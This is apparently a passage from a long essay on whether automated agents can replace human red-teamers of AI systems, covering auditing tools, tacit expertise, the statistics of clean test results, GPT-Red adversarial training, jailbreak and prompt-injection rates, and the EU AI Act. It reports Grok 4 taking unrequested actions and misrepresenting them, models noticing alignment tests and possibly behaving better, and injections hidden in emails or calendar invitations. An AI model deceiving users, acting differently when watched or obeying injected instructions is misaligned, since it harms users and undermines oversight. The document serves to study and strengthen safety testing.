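Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that all six also fell short of the level Epoch AI expects of its staff.

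Epoch AI's tasks did not include red-teaming, and an average across 11 tasks is weak evidence about any single skill. Still, Bowman decided for the automated auditor which of many results deserved attention, and a tester makes the same kind of decision after finding a strange reply.

### Behaviours that automated auditors found unprompted

There is also good evidence that automated auditors can find behaviour that nobody told them to look for. While Anthropic was preparing to release Claude 4, its red-teaming agent found what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a tendency for conversations to drift into expressions of spiritual joy. Nobody had planted this tendency, and few people would have thought to check for it. It is less clear whether it is a flaw.

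*Petri* also combined automated search with human interpretation. Anthropic released it in October 2025 with results for 14 models and 111 seeds, including cases in which models deceived people or reported wrongdoing on their own initiative. *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seeds to 181. The tool gave Grok 4 a high score for deceiving users, and the researchers found a recurring pattern behind the score by reading the conversations. Grok 4 would do something nobody had requested, then misrepresent what it had done when asked about it.

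People also decide what Petri tests. Anthropic's researchers spend most of their seed-writing time brainstorming, and draw on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. In a later search for harmful behaviour by agents, Anthropic again had researchers imagine the scenarios, then ran them with Petri and examined the results by hand. It automated the runs because it considers the number of possible behaviours far too large for people to test manually.

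Other tools need even more direction. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces SURF, which requires a description of a failure, such as contradicting users without reason, and searches for varied examples of it. The paper also observes that developers usually learn the full range of a model's failures only after release, from the varied ways people use it.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) provides a stronger counter-example, because the tool writes its own descriptions of what went wrong. It tested AI agents in 347 generated environments, collected 1,244 failures that it could explain and wrote 536 descriptions of them. A conventional scheme with eight fixed categories would have grouped many of these under headings such as "incomplete work". The tool could distinguish an agent that planned an action but never carried it out from one that kept researching and never delivered the file. Some of the failures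 recurred across different models. But the environments allowed the tool to verify whether an agent had done its task, so somebody had already defined success. The tool found new ways of failing at a defined task, whereas the listener who objected to GPT-4o's borrowed voice had noticed a problem outside the task.

An unguided search also turns up patterns that are not real. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, distinguish an example of a failure from a pattern, which must predict how the model will behave on new inputs. They found that the false discovery rate, the average share of reported patterns that are false, was between 40% and 95% for several existing methods that use language models to search.

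Their remedy is to demand stronger evidence when the search has tried more ideas. Each suspected pattern gets a number called an e-value, which works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the pattern is real. If it isn't real, the gambler should expect to end up with no more than $1. The method reports the *k* patterns with the highest e-values, for the largest *k* at which every one of them is at least

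*K*/(α*k*)

where *K* is the maximum number of patterns the search may test and α is the false discovery rate that the user will accept. With *K* = 20 and α = 0.1, a single reported pattern would need an e-value of 200, but if ten patterns were strong enough to report together, each would need only 20.

In the experiments, this reduced the false discovery rate to about the 10% target, but it also missed an average of 36% of the true discoveries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of these with a version that adjusts to the number of patterns actually tested. Still, a real pattern isn't necessarily a flaw. For example, one testable hypothesis they give is about how often a model draws orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens.

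### Who decides what is harmful?

Judging whether a pattern is harmful can require knowledge that most testers do not have. OpenAI asked scientists to assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, because a layperson could not tell a workable protocol from a useless one. Ahmad and colleagues recommend varying testers' age, gender, location and languages according to the system. OpenAI gave more weight to experience with misleading images and stereotypes when choosing testers for DALL-E 3, and to the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4.

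Feffer and colleagues found that the choice of testers affected which risks the exercises covered. The testers who kept returning to easy areas were mostly crowds of hired workers or volunteers. Subject experts chose other risks and explored them in more detail. But the experts also usually had more time, and sometimes had access to models without safety guardrails, so their knowledge was not the only difference. These observations come from past exercises and don't measure how many harms an outsider would miss.

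People with the relevant knowledge may also disagree with everyone else, and averaging the ratings can hide this. Suppose ten people rate a reply, and only the two from a particular region recognise it as a serious insult. A majority vote would record the reply as harmless, even though those two may have been recruited to catch such insults. A judge model trained on the majority's verdicts would learn the same mistake. This is a large problem for a product like ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users in every culture.

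Recruiting varied testers only partly solves this, because the developer usually decides which areas to test before looking for people who know them. If nobody at the company suspects that a model gives bad legal advice in a certain country, the company has no reason to hire a lawyer from there. Ahmad and colleagues account for this by letting outside testers add areas to the list, and OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions for exploratory work. OpenAI expects the shortage of suitable judges to get worse, because recognizing a dangerous answer will require more knowledge as models become more capable.

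## Whether agents can acquire expert judgement

If suitable human judges become scarce, developers will want agents that have learned the judges' skill. A long-standing argument holds that agents cannot learn all of it, because experts cannot state much of what they know and machines learn only what somebody has stated.

Both premises are too strong. Interviewers have helped nurses and hackers name cues that they could not name at first. The programs of the 1980s did depend on what experts could state, but modern agents also learn from records of what people do and from the results of their own attempts. Even if both premises were true, a machine might reach the expert's answers without the expert's knowledge.

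### Dreyfus and the five stages of skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, based their version of the argument on how people learn. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), which they wrote for the US Air Force, describes five stages of learning a skill. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* later applied the stages to computers, using driving as one example.

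A novice driver follows a rule, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, which is easier to learn from a few examples than from a description. There are soon too many cues to follow, so a competent driver chooses a plan and ignores cues that are irrelevant to it. A proficient driver feels that the car is entering a wet bend too fast but still has to work out whether to brake, while an expert slows down without deliberating.

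On this account, people rely on rules mainly before they become experts. Experts asked for their rules can only recall those they learned as beginners, and a program built from those rules will be "at best competent". Stuart Dreyfus tested part of this on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard about once a second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. He evidently did not need much conscious calculation, but one player's games cannot show that experts don't follow rules unconsciously.

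The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy object that there is no evidence for separate stages, and that experts often solve problems slowly, for example by looking ahead in chess. The Dreyfus brothers accept that experts deliberate when they have time, but think experts do so by questioning an intuition rather than returning to rules. Security testers seem to do some of both, since the reverse engineers in Votipka and colleagues' study guessed by recognition and then checked their guesses methodically.

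### The expert systems of the 1980s

Expert systems were programs that applied rules taken from specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections from test results and estimated how reliable each diagnosis was. Such programs could be useful in a narrow field, but their builders had great trouble getting the rules.

When Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, suggested a rule to a specialist, the specialist would agree, then add that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it wasn't true. Feigenbaum worried that knowledge would turn into "ten thousand special cases". Dreyfus and Dreyfus replied that expertise consists of those cases. Arthur Samuel had a similar problem with a draughts program that he began in 1947 and improved with advice from masters. It once beat a state champion, who then beat it in six games by post. Samuel concluded that the experts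 did not know enough about their own thinking.

Tom Gruber's *Knowledge Acquisition* calls this difficulty the main reason such systems never became widespread. Companies preferred databases, which were much easier to build and maintain. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) points out that even the rules that builders did obtain often did not specify the limits of the knowledge behind them. For example, a rule that treats any openly readable file server as a serious flaw will be wrong about a server that exists to publish files.

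Some fields have no experts to interview. *Learning Linear Causal Models* gives the exploration of volcanoes and sea beds as examples. A newly released AI model is similar, because nobody has had time to become an expert at attacking it.

### Collins and knowledge that depends on social life

Harry Collins makes a narrower claim than the Dreyfus brothers. He distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge and argues that only collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society, resists automation. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins argues that intelligence belongs to societies more than to individual brains. Children learn to speak, and learn what counts as true or decent, in a small group of people they trust, whereas a language model starts with the internet, where a society's shared values appear alongside the views of its outliers.

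Collins concedes that a program can beat anyone at a game with fixed rules after a day or two of playing itself. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, extend this to sciences such as molecular biology, where they think researchers agree so closely on methods that much of the work is solving set puzzles. By the same reasoning, an agent should be able to learn to check whether a website shows one customer's invoices to another, but deciding whether a chatbot's reply humiliates someone would be much harder.

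Collins and Thorne's best example of collective knowledge is how experts choose what to ignore. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked their standard method of detection. One thought it was professionally written, but the group decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the paper and journal mostly cited a small circle of authors, and the argument resembled those of earlier cranks. Collins and Thorne think physicists learn to recognise such signs mostly through conversation in closed groups.

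This is close to a tester's skill of deciding what to skip, and it carries the same risk of missing something important. One physicist acknowledged that the group might be overlooking an unknown Einstein. Machines are held back partly by a lack of access. Collins and Thorne say that language models do not have access to these conversations, but they accept that a model could in principle learn from speech. An agent that sat in on a red team's meetings for a year would have some of the experience they consider necessary.

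### Learning without stated rules

By 1992 the Dreyfus brothers had accepted that machines could learn without anyone stating the rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, explain that a neural network adjusts its internal connections until it gives the right answers to a set of examples. They still doubted whether the network would treat new cases as a person would.

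They illustrate this with a story they call a legend, in which the US army trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did well even on photographs it had not seen, but failed completely on a new set. The original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. A network trained on secure and insecure websites could similarly learn that old-fashioned pages are insecure. It would do well until it was tested on a modern page with a serious flaw.

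Dreyfus and Dreyfus nevertheless saw no theoretical reason why networks could not become experts in isolated fields such as chess, where human needs and desires matter little. The history of Go supports their view. Strong Go players often choose moves by a sense of good shape that they cannot fully explain, and programs built on hand-written rules remained weak for decades. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million recorded positions, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and no human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee.

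Go is therefore a clear counter-example to the claim that machines learn only what people state. But a learner gets much better feedback from Go than from red-teaming. Even a game between two beginners produces a winner, whereas an agent attacking a well-defended system may never succeed. If one attempt in 10,000 works, a batch of 500 attempts has only about a 5% chance of containing a success (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰), so the agent learns nothing about what works from most batches. A red-teamer may also have to decide what counts as a flaw, while a Go player can rely on the rules to define a win.

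An agent can get a clear result after every game and still have gaps in its judgement. In 2022 researchers trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, and it won more than 97% of games. The attacking program did not play Go well in general, but it led KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged badly. Skilled human players then learned to do the same. KataGo had learned mainly from games against itself, so it had little practice with positions that its own style of play seldom produced. Human testers have a similar problem when they search only where they expect to find flaws.

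### Writing the cues down

The simplest way to transfer expertise to an agent is still to write the expert's cues into its instructions. This should work better now than it did in the 1980s, because a language model can partly interpret a loosely worded cue, while an expert system needed every term defined. The ARTEMIS hint experiment gives some support for this, since substantial hints probably helped the agent find flaws it had missed. But the people who wrote those hints already knew where the flaws were, and cues written for an unfamiliar network would have to be much more general.

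Examples may work better than definitions, as the Dreyfus brothers would expect and Feffer and colleagues' experiment tentatively suggests. The system in *Agent Hacks Agents* suggests a way to fix rules that don't state when they apply. People could write down when each expert cue should apply and what would refute it, then let an agent test the cue.

A checklist could give an agent much of the ability to recognise familiar situations, and some guidance on where to search first. It could also list known kinds of harm, which would help the agent judge which findings matter. It would help least with noticing anomalies, because nobody can list every surprise in advance. To improve the checklist, its writers would need to know how often each cue led to a flaw and how often it wasted the agent's time. Otherwise, the checklist would include cues that experts wrongly believe are useful alongside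 those that work.

### Recording experts at work

An agent could also learn from recordings of experts, as AlphaGo did. Gluck and colleagues collected suitable material from their five hackers, using software that logged every command and the system's response, as well as browser activity, clipboard contents and network traffic. An agent could learn from such logs that experts tend to try a particular command after a particular response, even if no expert could explain why.

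There is very little data compared with Go. Five people with 30 minutes each produced at most two and a half hours of hacking. Gluck and colleagues collected it to model how attackers think, and they do not report training an agent on it. They also designed the puzzles to bring out biases such as anchoring (relying too heavily on one piece of information), so an agent that simply imitated these hackers would learn their mistakes too.

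Imitation has two further problems. First, recordings contain little trace of what an expert noticed and rightly ignored. A tester who reads 200 lines of scan results and acts on one leaves no record of why the other 199 seemed harmless, unless they mention it while thinking aloud. Second, small errors add up. If an agent chooses an acceptable next step 98% of the time, it has a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake (0.98⁵⁰). After a mistake, it may be in a situation that no expert in the recordings faced.

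Recordings of experts at work seem best suited to teaching an agent to recognise familiar situations and to choose where to search and when to give up. They could also teach it how experts follow up an anomaly, but would be less help with noticing one. To teach it to judge findings, they would have to include the experts' reports and the client's response. The agent's trainers would also need to know which flaws the experts missed, so that the agent did not learn to miss them too. Planting flaws in the systems before the experts are recorded would provide some of this information.

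### Learning from an automatic score

Reinforcement learning with automatic scoring has produced the most impressive results so far. GPT-Red learned by attacking other models, without anyone having to describe the cues it came to use, and its attacks outperformed the human ones in OpenAI's 2026 comparison. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that agents learn only from what experts can state.

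Reinforcement learning can also work for less clear-cut tasks, but Rosu and Wang found when training their auditor that the reward must be chosen carefully. The training included harmless targets, and false alarms on them reduced the auditor's reward, a kind of feedback that human testers rarely get.

With enough practice, this method could teach an agent recognition and a sense of where to search, although GPT-Red's scenarios did not test whether it could choose where to search. The agent could also learn when to stop if each attempt reduced its reward. It would learn to notice anomalies only if doing so eventually raised its score. Most importantly, its judgement of which findings matter would be only as good as the score's measure of their importance. The method needs a reliable score for very many attempts, which is hardest to provide for harms that nobody has yet defined.

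An agent could combine these methods by starting with a checklist, learning from recordings and then practising on systems with planted flaws. AlphaGo's history suggests that human examples are useful at the start but not always necessary. Combining the methods would not settle where the standard for a serious finding comes from.

### What people care about

Sceptics can accept what happened in Go and still argue that the unwritten part of expertise concerns what people value. Collins and Thorne tested something close to this in April 2025 with the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant chooses box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to box B raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three.

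Collins and Thorne made the players in the Monty Hall problem survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 language models they tried advised switching. All ten people whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which provides milk and meat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which contains one two times out of three. Two of the ten recognised that the prize might have changed in value even though they wrongly thought the two remaining boxes had equal odds.

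The researchers had discarded four other people's answers, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the solution to the original puzzle. Even if all four count as failures, ten of 14 people passed and no model did, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But Collins and Thorne had first explained the standard puzzle and its solution to the people, which may have drawn their attention to the new detail. The models only had to answer the question, so their answers do not show whether they could have worked out a goat's value if asked. The models also dated from early 2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them.

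Collins and Thorne predicted that models would solve the puzzle within a year or two, because people would have written about it by then. They explain an earlier improvement similarly. In 2023 ChatGPT gave the standard answer even when the boxes had glass doors that let the contestant see the car. Later versions got this right, and Collins and Thorne presume that the models had picked up the answer from online discussion or that developers had inserted it.

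This explanation is difficult to test, because any failure can be put down to missing text and any success to text that has since appeared. It is also hard to square with one of their own examples, a version Collins invented in which the goats soil the floor on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". It seems unlikely that many people had written about that version, so the model probably applied something more general.

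The main reply to the sceptics is that people have written down far more about their values than the sceptics suggest. Novels, complaints, court judgments and arguments on internet forums are full of evidence about what people resent and forgive. Models also learn from human ratings. Collins describes how trainers rank a model's replies and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The trainers need not explain their choices, so a ranking can pass on a standard that nobody has put into words.

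Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Davies's definition concerns the internal structure that explains a system's behaviour and does not require the system to have grown up in a society. Collins could therefore accept Budding's conclusion and still deny that models have collective tacit knowledge.

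Ratings are an imperfect way to teach values, though. They helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and they pass on only the raters' standards. Both problems concern whom developers ask and what they ask, so they don't rule out a model learning from better ratings.

### A result that would decide

A fair test would need judgements that no model's training data could have covered. Researchers could ask members of several close-knit communities, such as the staff of a hospital ward or speakers of a regional dialect, to collect chatbot replies that would cause serious trouble in their community. The researchers would mix these with harmless replies, so that an agent could not score well by flagging everything, and keep the set unpublished. Other members of each community, outsiders and agents would then try to pick out the harmful replies without being told what kind of harm to look for.

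If Collins is right, the agents would do about as badly as the outsiders, and would improve only after the community's reasons appeared in writing. If the agents matched the insiders on replies they had never seen, and did so repeatedly with new communities, he would be wrong about this kind of judgement.

If the agents failed, the researchers could give them recordings of the community's conversations and thousands of its members' ratings, then test them on new replies. If the agents then succeeded, their earlier failure would have come from a lack of access to the community, which developers could provide. If they still failed but human newcomers succeeded with the same material, that would be good evidence for the sceptics' view that some expert judgement depends on a life in society that these agents do not have.

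## What a clean automated test shows about an AI system

Developers already use automated tests to help decide whether to release a model, even though agents may lack some of an expert's judgement. When such a test finds nothing, either the system has no flaw of the kind the tester was looking for, or the tester missed it. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how likely each explanation is.

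### How much a clean result should reassure

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that an email assistant has a particular kind of flaw, and runs an automated tester that finds 69% of such flaws. The 50% is invented. The 69% comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which people broke every scenario and an automated search broke 69% of them. The same search could do much better or worse on another system. The results below are therefore illustrative.

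Imagine 200 assistants like this one. About 100 have the flaw, and the tester finds it in 69 of them and misses it in 31. The other 100 have no flaw, so they also get clean results, provided the tester raises no false alarms. Of the 131 assistants with clean results, 31 have the flaw, or about 24%. In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw before the test and *d* is the share of such flaws that the tester finds, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is

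*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

The starting figure matters a great deal. If the developer had put the chance of a flaw at 90%, perhaps because the assistant was a hurried first version, a clean result from the same tester would lower it to 74%. If the developer had started at 10%, the same result would lower it to 3%.

Adding another tester can help a lot or not at all. If the new tester also finds 69% of flaws, and its misses are unrelated to the original tester's, it will overlook about ten of the 31 flawed assistants that the original tester passed. An assistant that passes both tests then has a 9% chance of being flawed. If the new tester misses the same flaws as the original, it will overlook all 31. An additional tester's value therefore depends on how many previously missed flaws it would find, which may be very different from its overall success rate.

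| Tests, all with clean results | Chance that the flaw is still there |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One tester | 24% |
| Two testers with unrelated misses | 9% |
| Two testers, where one finds a third of what the other misses | 17% |
| Two testers with identical blind spots | 24% |
| Any number of testers, if the flaw is outside the threat model | 50% |

The last row is the most troublesome. If the threat model lets the attacker control only emails, no number of clean results will show whether the assistant also obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations. If there is a separate 50% chance of a flaw like that, the chance that the assistant has at least one of the two flaws is 54%, even after clean results from two testers with unrelated misses. OpenAI had the same problem with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, so good results on them were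 no evidence about it.

Feffer and colleagues conclude from their study of instructions that a test's designers decide which risks it covers, whether or not they realise it. They recommend publishing the instructions along with the results, because readers cannot interpret the results without them.

### Estimating what two testers both missed

Comparing two testers' findings gives some indication of whether their misses are related, which nobody knows in practice. In October 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown software flaws, compared two automated tools, Fuzzilli and BigSleep, on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software random or mutated inputs to see what makes it fail. BigSleep uses a language model to review newly added code once a day and write a test case for each bug it finds.

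Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, reports that BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities between April and September 2026 and Fuzzilli found 37. Which tool led depended on what Groß counted. BigSleep filed more reports in total, 441 to 316, but Fuzzilli had more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, 178 to 95. BigSleep led again when Groß excluded duplicates and counted only reports that had led to a fix.

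About 25% of the specific bugs appeared on both lists. Groß warns that this way of comparing tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that engineers fix a bug after one tool reports it, so the other tool can no longer find it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%.

The overlap between two tools' findings can be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a later catch is marked. Suppose nine of Fuzzilli's 37 vulnerabilities, about a quarter, are also among BigSleep's 45. If Fuzzilli's 37 are a fair sample of all the vulnerabilities in the code, then BigSleep found about a quarter of the total, which would be 45 × 37 / 9, or 185. The tools found 73 different vulnerabilities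 between them, so both would have missed 112.

With an overlap of 60%, the tools would share 22 vulnerabilities, the estimated total would fall to 76, and both tools would have missed about 16. These figures treat the overlap as a share of the shorter list. If it is a share of all the vulnerabilities on either list, the estimates of what both missed fall from 112 and 16 to 38 and three. Estimates from three to 112 are too far apart to guide a decision about V8, but they show how much the result depends on measuring the overlap properly.

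Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, of which 100 are invisible to both testers. Each tester finds 60 of the other 100, and 36 of these are the same. The formula gives a total of 60 × 60 / 36, or 100. The testers found 84 different flaws between them, so the estimate implies that they missed 16, when they really missed 116. The invisible flaws appear on neither tester's list, so nothing in the lists would reveal the mistake.

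The estimate can also be too high. If a fuzzer is good at finding one kind of bug and a language model another, they will share few findings even when together they have found nearly everything. A small overlap could therefore mean that many flaws remain or that the testers have different strengths. A large overlap could mean that few flaws remain or that the testers search in the same way, as two agents running on the same language model might.

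At either level of overlap, each tool found vulnerabilities the other missed, and Groß recommends using both. The comparison does not show which tool gives better value, because Google has not tuned either one for cost per bug. The comparison involved ordinary software, where engineers can usually tell whether two reports describe the same bug. It may be harder to tell whether two strange chatbot replies reflect the same flaw.

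### Training a model against its own red-teamer

OpenAI used GPT-Red to train and test GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red's 0.05% success rate with direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol measures the model's resistance to that one attacker.

Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses and an attacker finds 69 of them. The developer trains those 69 away and tests again with the same attacker, which now finds nothing, although 31 weaknesses remain. The attacker missed those 31 the first time, so missing them again is no evidence that they are gone.

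This example assumes that training removes only the weaknesses that the attacker found. Training could also teach the model something general, such as to ignore any instruction that arrives in an email, and so remove weaknesses that nobody has discovered. OpenAI tested for this by keeping some attacks and scenarios out of training. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back whole datasets and everything involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, which is a real improvement on attacks it had not seen but well short of 99.95%.

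GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a dataset from Gray Swan's 2025 competition. This is better evidence of general resistance because people wrote those attacks. But they wrote them for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6, which a real attacker would do.

The gains did not clearly extend to jailbreaks, which GPT-Red had practised less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety, says that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in tests where an attacker adapts over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model did better in such tests, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and that differed considerably from the ones used in it.

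Indirect injections, which arrive in material the model reads, are also harder to stop than direct ones. GPT-Red's indirect injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that this is a rate per attempt, not the probability of a breach in real use. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell to 0.21%, which would lower that chance to 19%. Real attempts are not independent, so both the 98% and 19% figures are probably too high for a typical scenario. The tests also left out the extra protections around the model in OpenAI's products.

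OpenAI's main argument for this method is that it scales. People need a lot of time to design and run a red-teaming exercise, and they cannot write enough varied attacks to train a model. A model trained on a small, fixed set of attacks may learn to recognise those and remain vulnerable to others. An automated attacker can keep producing new attacks, and each stronger model can be used to build a stronger attacker. OpenAI reports that, on its hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, without refusing more legitimate requests or losing ability elsewhere.

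This is a strong argument for training with GPT-Red, but a weaker one for relying on it to decide when the training has worked. OpenAI doesn't propose relying on it for that, and says it will continue to use human and third-party red-teamers, along with other safeguards and monitoring.

### Outside testers and the same model

OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 illustrates why OpenAI needs other testers. The search concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It used more than 700,000 hours on A100-class chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. With the safeguards switched on, the best jailbreak it found let an attacker complete 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same jailbreak didn't let an attacker complete any of the tasks.

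AISI tested the safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI improved the safeguards in response and worked to block each reported jailbreak, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

The 0% therefore describes one attack, and would be badly misleading as a measure of whether anyone could jailbreak the model. However, the two results are not a fair comparison of OpenAI's search and AISI. AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and immediately see how the safeguards had classified each message, which a real attacker could not do. The system card also does not report whether AISI's last success came before or after the final improvements, or how much of its work AISI did by hand. The case supports using independent testers with good access, whether human or automated.

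A determined tester can usually find a way to break a model, so the effort required may be a better measure than whether anyone succeeded. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. A pass-or-fail result would not have shown this difference, because the experts broke both models.

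A clean result is also less informative if the model recognised that it was being tested, as models sometimes do, because it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. This matters most when testers are looking for misbehaviour that the model might start on its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports that Apollo Research saw GPT-5.6 Sol mention being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure could mean that the model was less aware of being tested or that it mentioned its awareness less often.

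Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already added a warning to the GPT-6 Astra system card that the lack of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

### What people lose when they stop testing

If agents take over most of the testing, people may become worse at finding the flaws that agents miss. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators with the ones they can't, such as taking over when something unusual happens. But operators get little practice at running the process if they spend their days watching a machine. Bainbridge also pointed out that operators at the time relied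 on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without it in the three months after.

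The fall is too large to attribute easily to chance, but lost skill is only one possible explanation. The researchers compared two periods, so the patients or working conditions may have changed. The centres carried out many more examinations after the AI arrived, 1,382 in all, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier, which suggests that something besides their skill had changed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.

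The study is only indirect evidence about red-teamers. A doctor using the AI still examines the patient, though they may start waiting for the system to highlight something, whereas a red-teaming agent can do the whole search itself. But a tester who only reviews an agent's reports will get less practice at deciding where to look. Radiologists' first impressions also seem to depend on regular practice.

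Automation may also remove the easy work that beginners learn from. Kara Sprague, the head of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said in an interview that she expects routine flaws to pay less as automated tools make them easier to find (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). Many experts in earlier studies traced their hunches to flaws they had seen before. If newcomers can no longer earn a living from simple flaws, fewer may stay long enough to learn to recognise difficult ones.

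None of this would matter much if agents eventually found everything that people find. But an organisation can't easily check whether they do once it has no one left who can search without agents.

### What European law asks for

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models with up-to-date methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The category broadly covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

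The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists red-teaming as one of several suitable ways to evaluate a model. It also calls for open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, which should help find flaws outside the threat model. Signatories must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators. The code makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched early for suitable evaluators and found none.

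The Act and the code let developers decide how much of the testing people should do. An attacker like GPT-Red could probably do much of the adversarial testing that the Act requires. But a developer that has signed the code could not normally rely on a clean result from its own attacker alone, because the attacker would provide neither open-ended testing nor an independent view.

The Act treats high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, differently. Once those rules apply, developers will have to test their systems against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance. Automated tests suit this requirement well, but a system could pass them all and still have a flaw that nobody thought to define.

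### Ways to divide the work

The simplest way to divide the work is for agents to search and people to check what they report. Agents can search widely with little human effort, but people then see only what the agents select, unless they also read the raw records, as Bowman did when looking for the saboteurs. Ahmad and colleagues prefer to have people explore a new system first and then turn their discoveries into automated tests. That makes better use of human judgement, but it depends on people finding the important problems early. People and agents can also test separately and then compare their findings. They will duplicate some work, but they won't pick up each other's assumptions. The overlap between their findings will also give a rough idea of how much both have missed.

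The best argument for heavier automation is that systems change too often for people to retest them fully. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol less resistant to jailbreaks than before and adjusted what they would refuse. A clean result for one version may therefore not hold for the next. Automated tests can run on every version, and OpenAI said it would keep running them on GPT-5.6 after release. Attackers can use automated tools too, so they may find a flaw first if defenders are slow. *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how Google uses its Gemini models to automate finding, sorting and fixing flaws in Chrome, so that fixes reach users sooner. Automated attackers are also now probably better than most individual testers at some well-defined tasks, including prompt injection.

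The case for more human effort depends mainly on people missing different flaws than automated testers do. Suppose the developer of the email assistant already has a clean result from the agent that finds 69% of flaws, and can afford either a dozen more runs or one person who finds only 40%. If the extra runs miss the same flaws as the first, another clean result leaves the chance of a flaw at 24%. If the person's misses are unrelated to the agent's, a clean result from the person lowers it to 16%. Both assumptions are simplified, since repeated runs of an agent do vary and some flaws are hard for people and agents alike. A different kind of automated tool might also provide the independence more cheaply, as the fuzzer did for Google.

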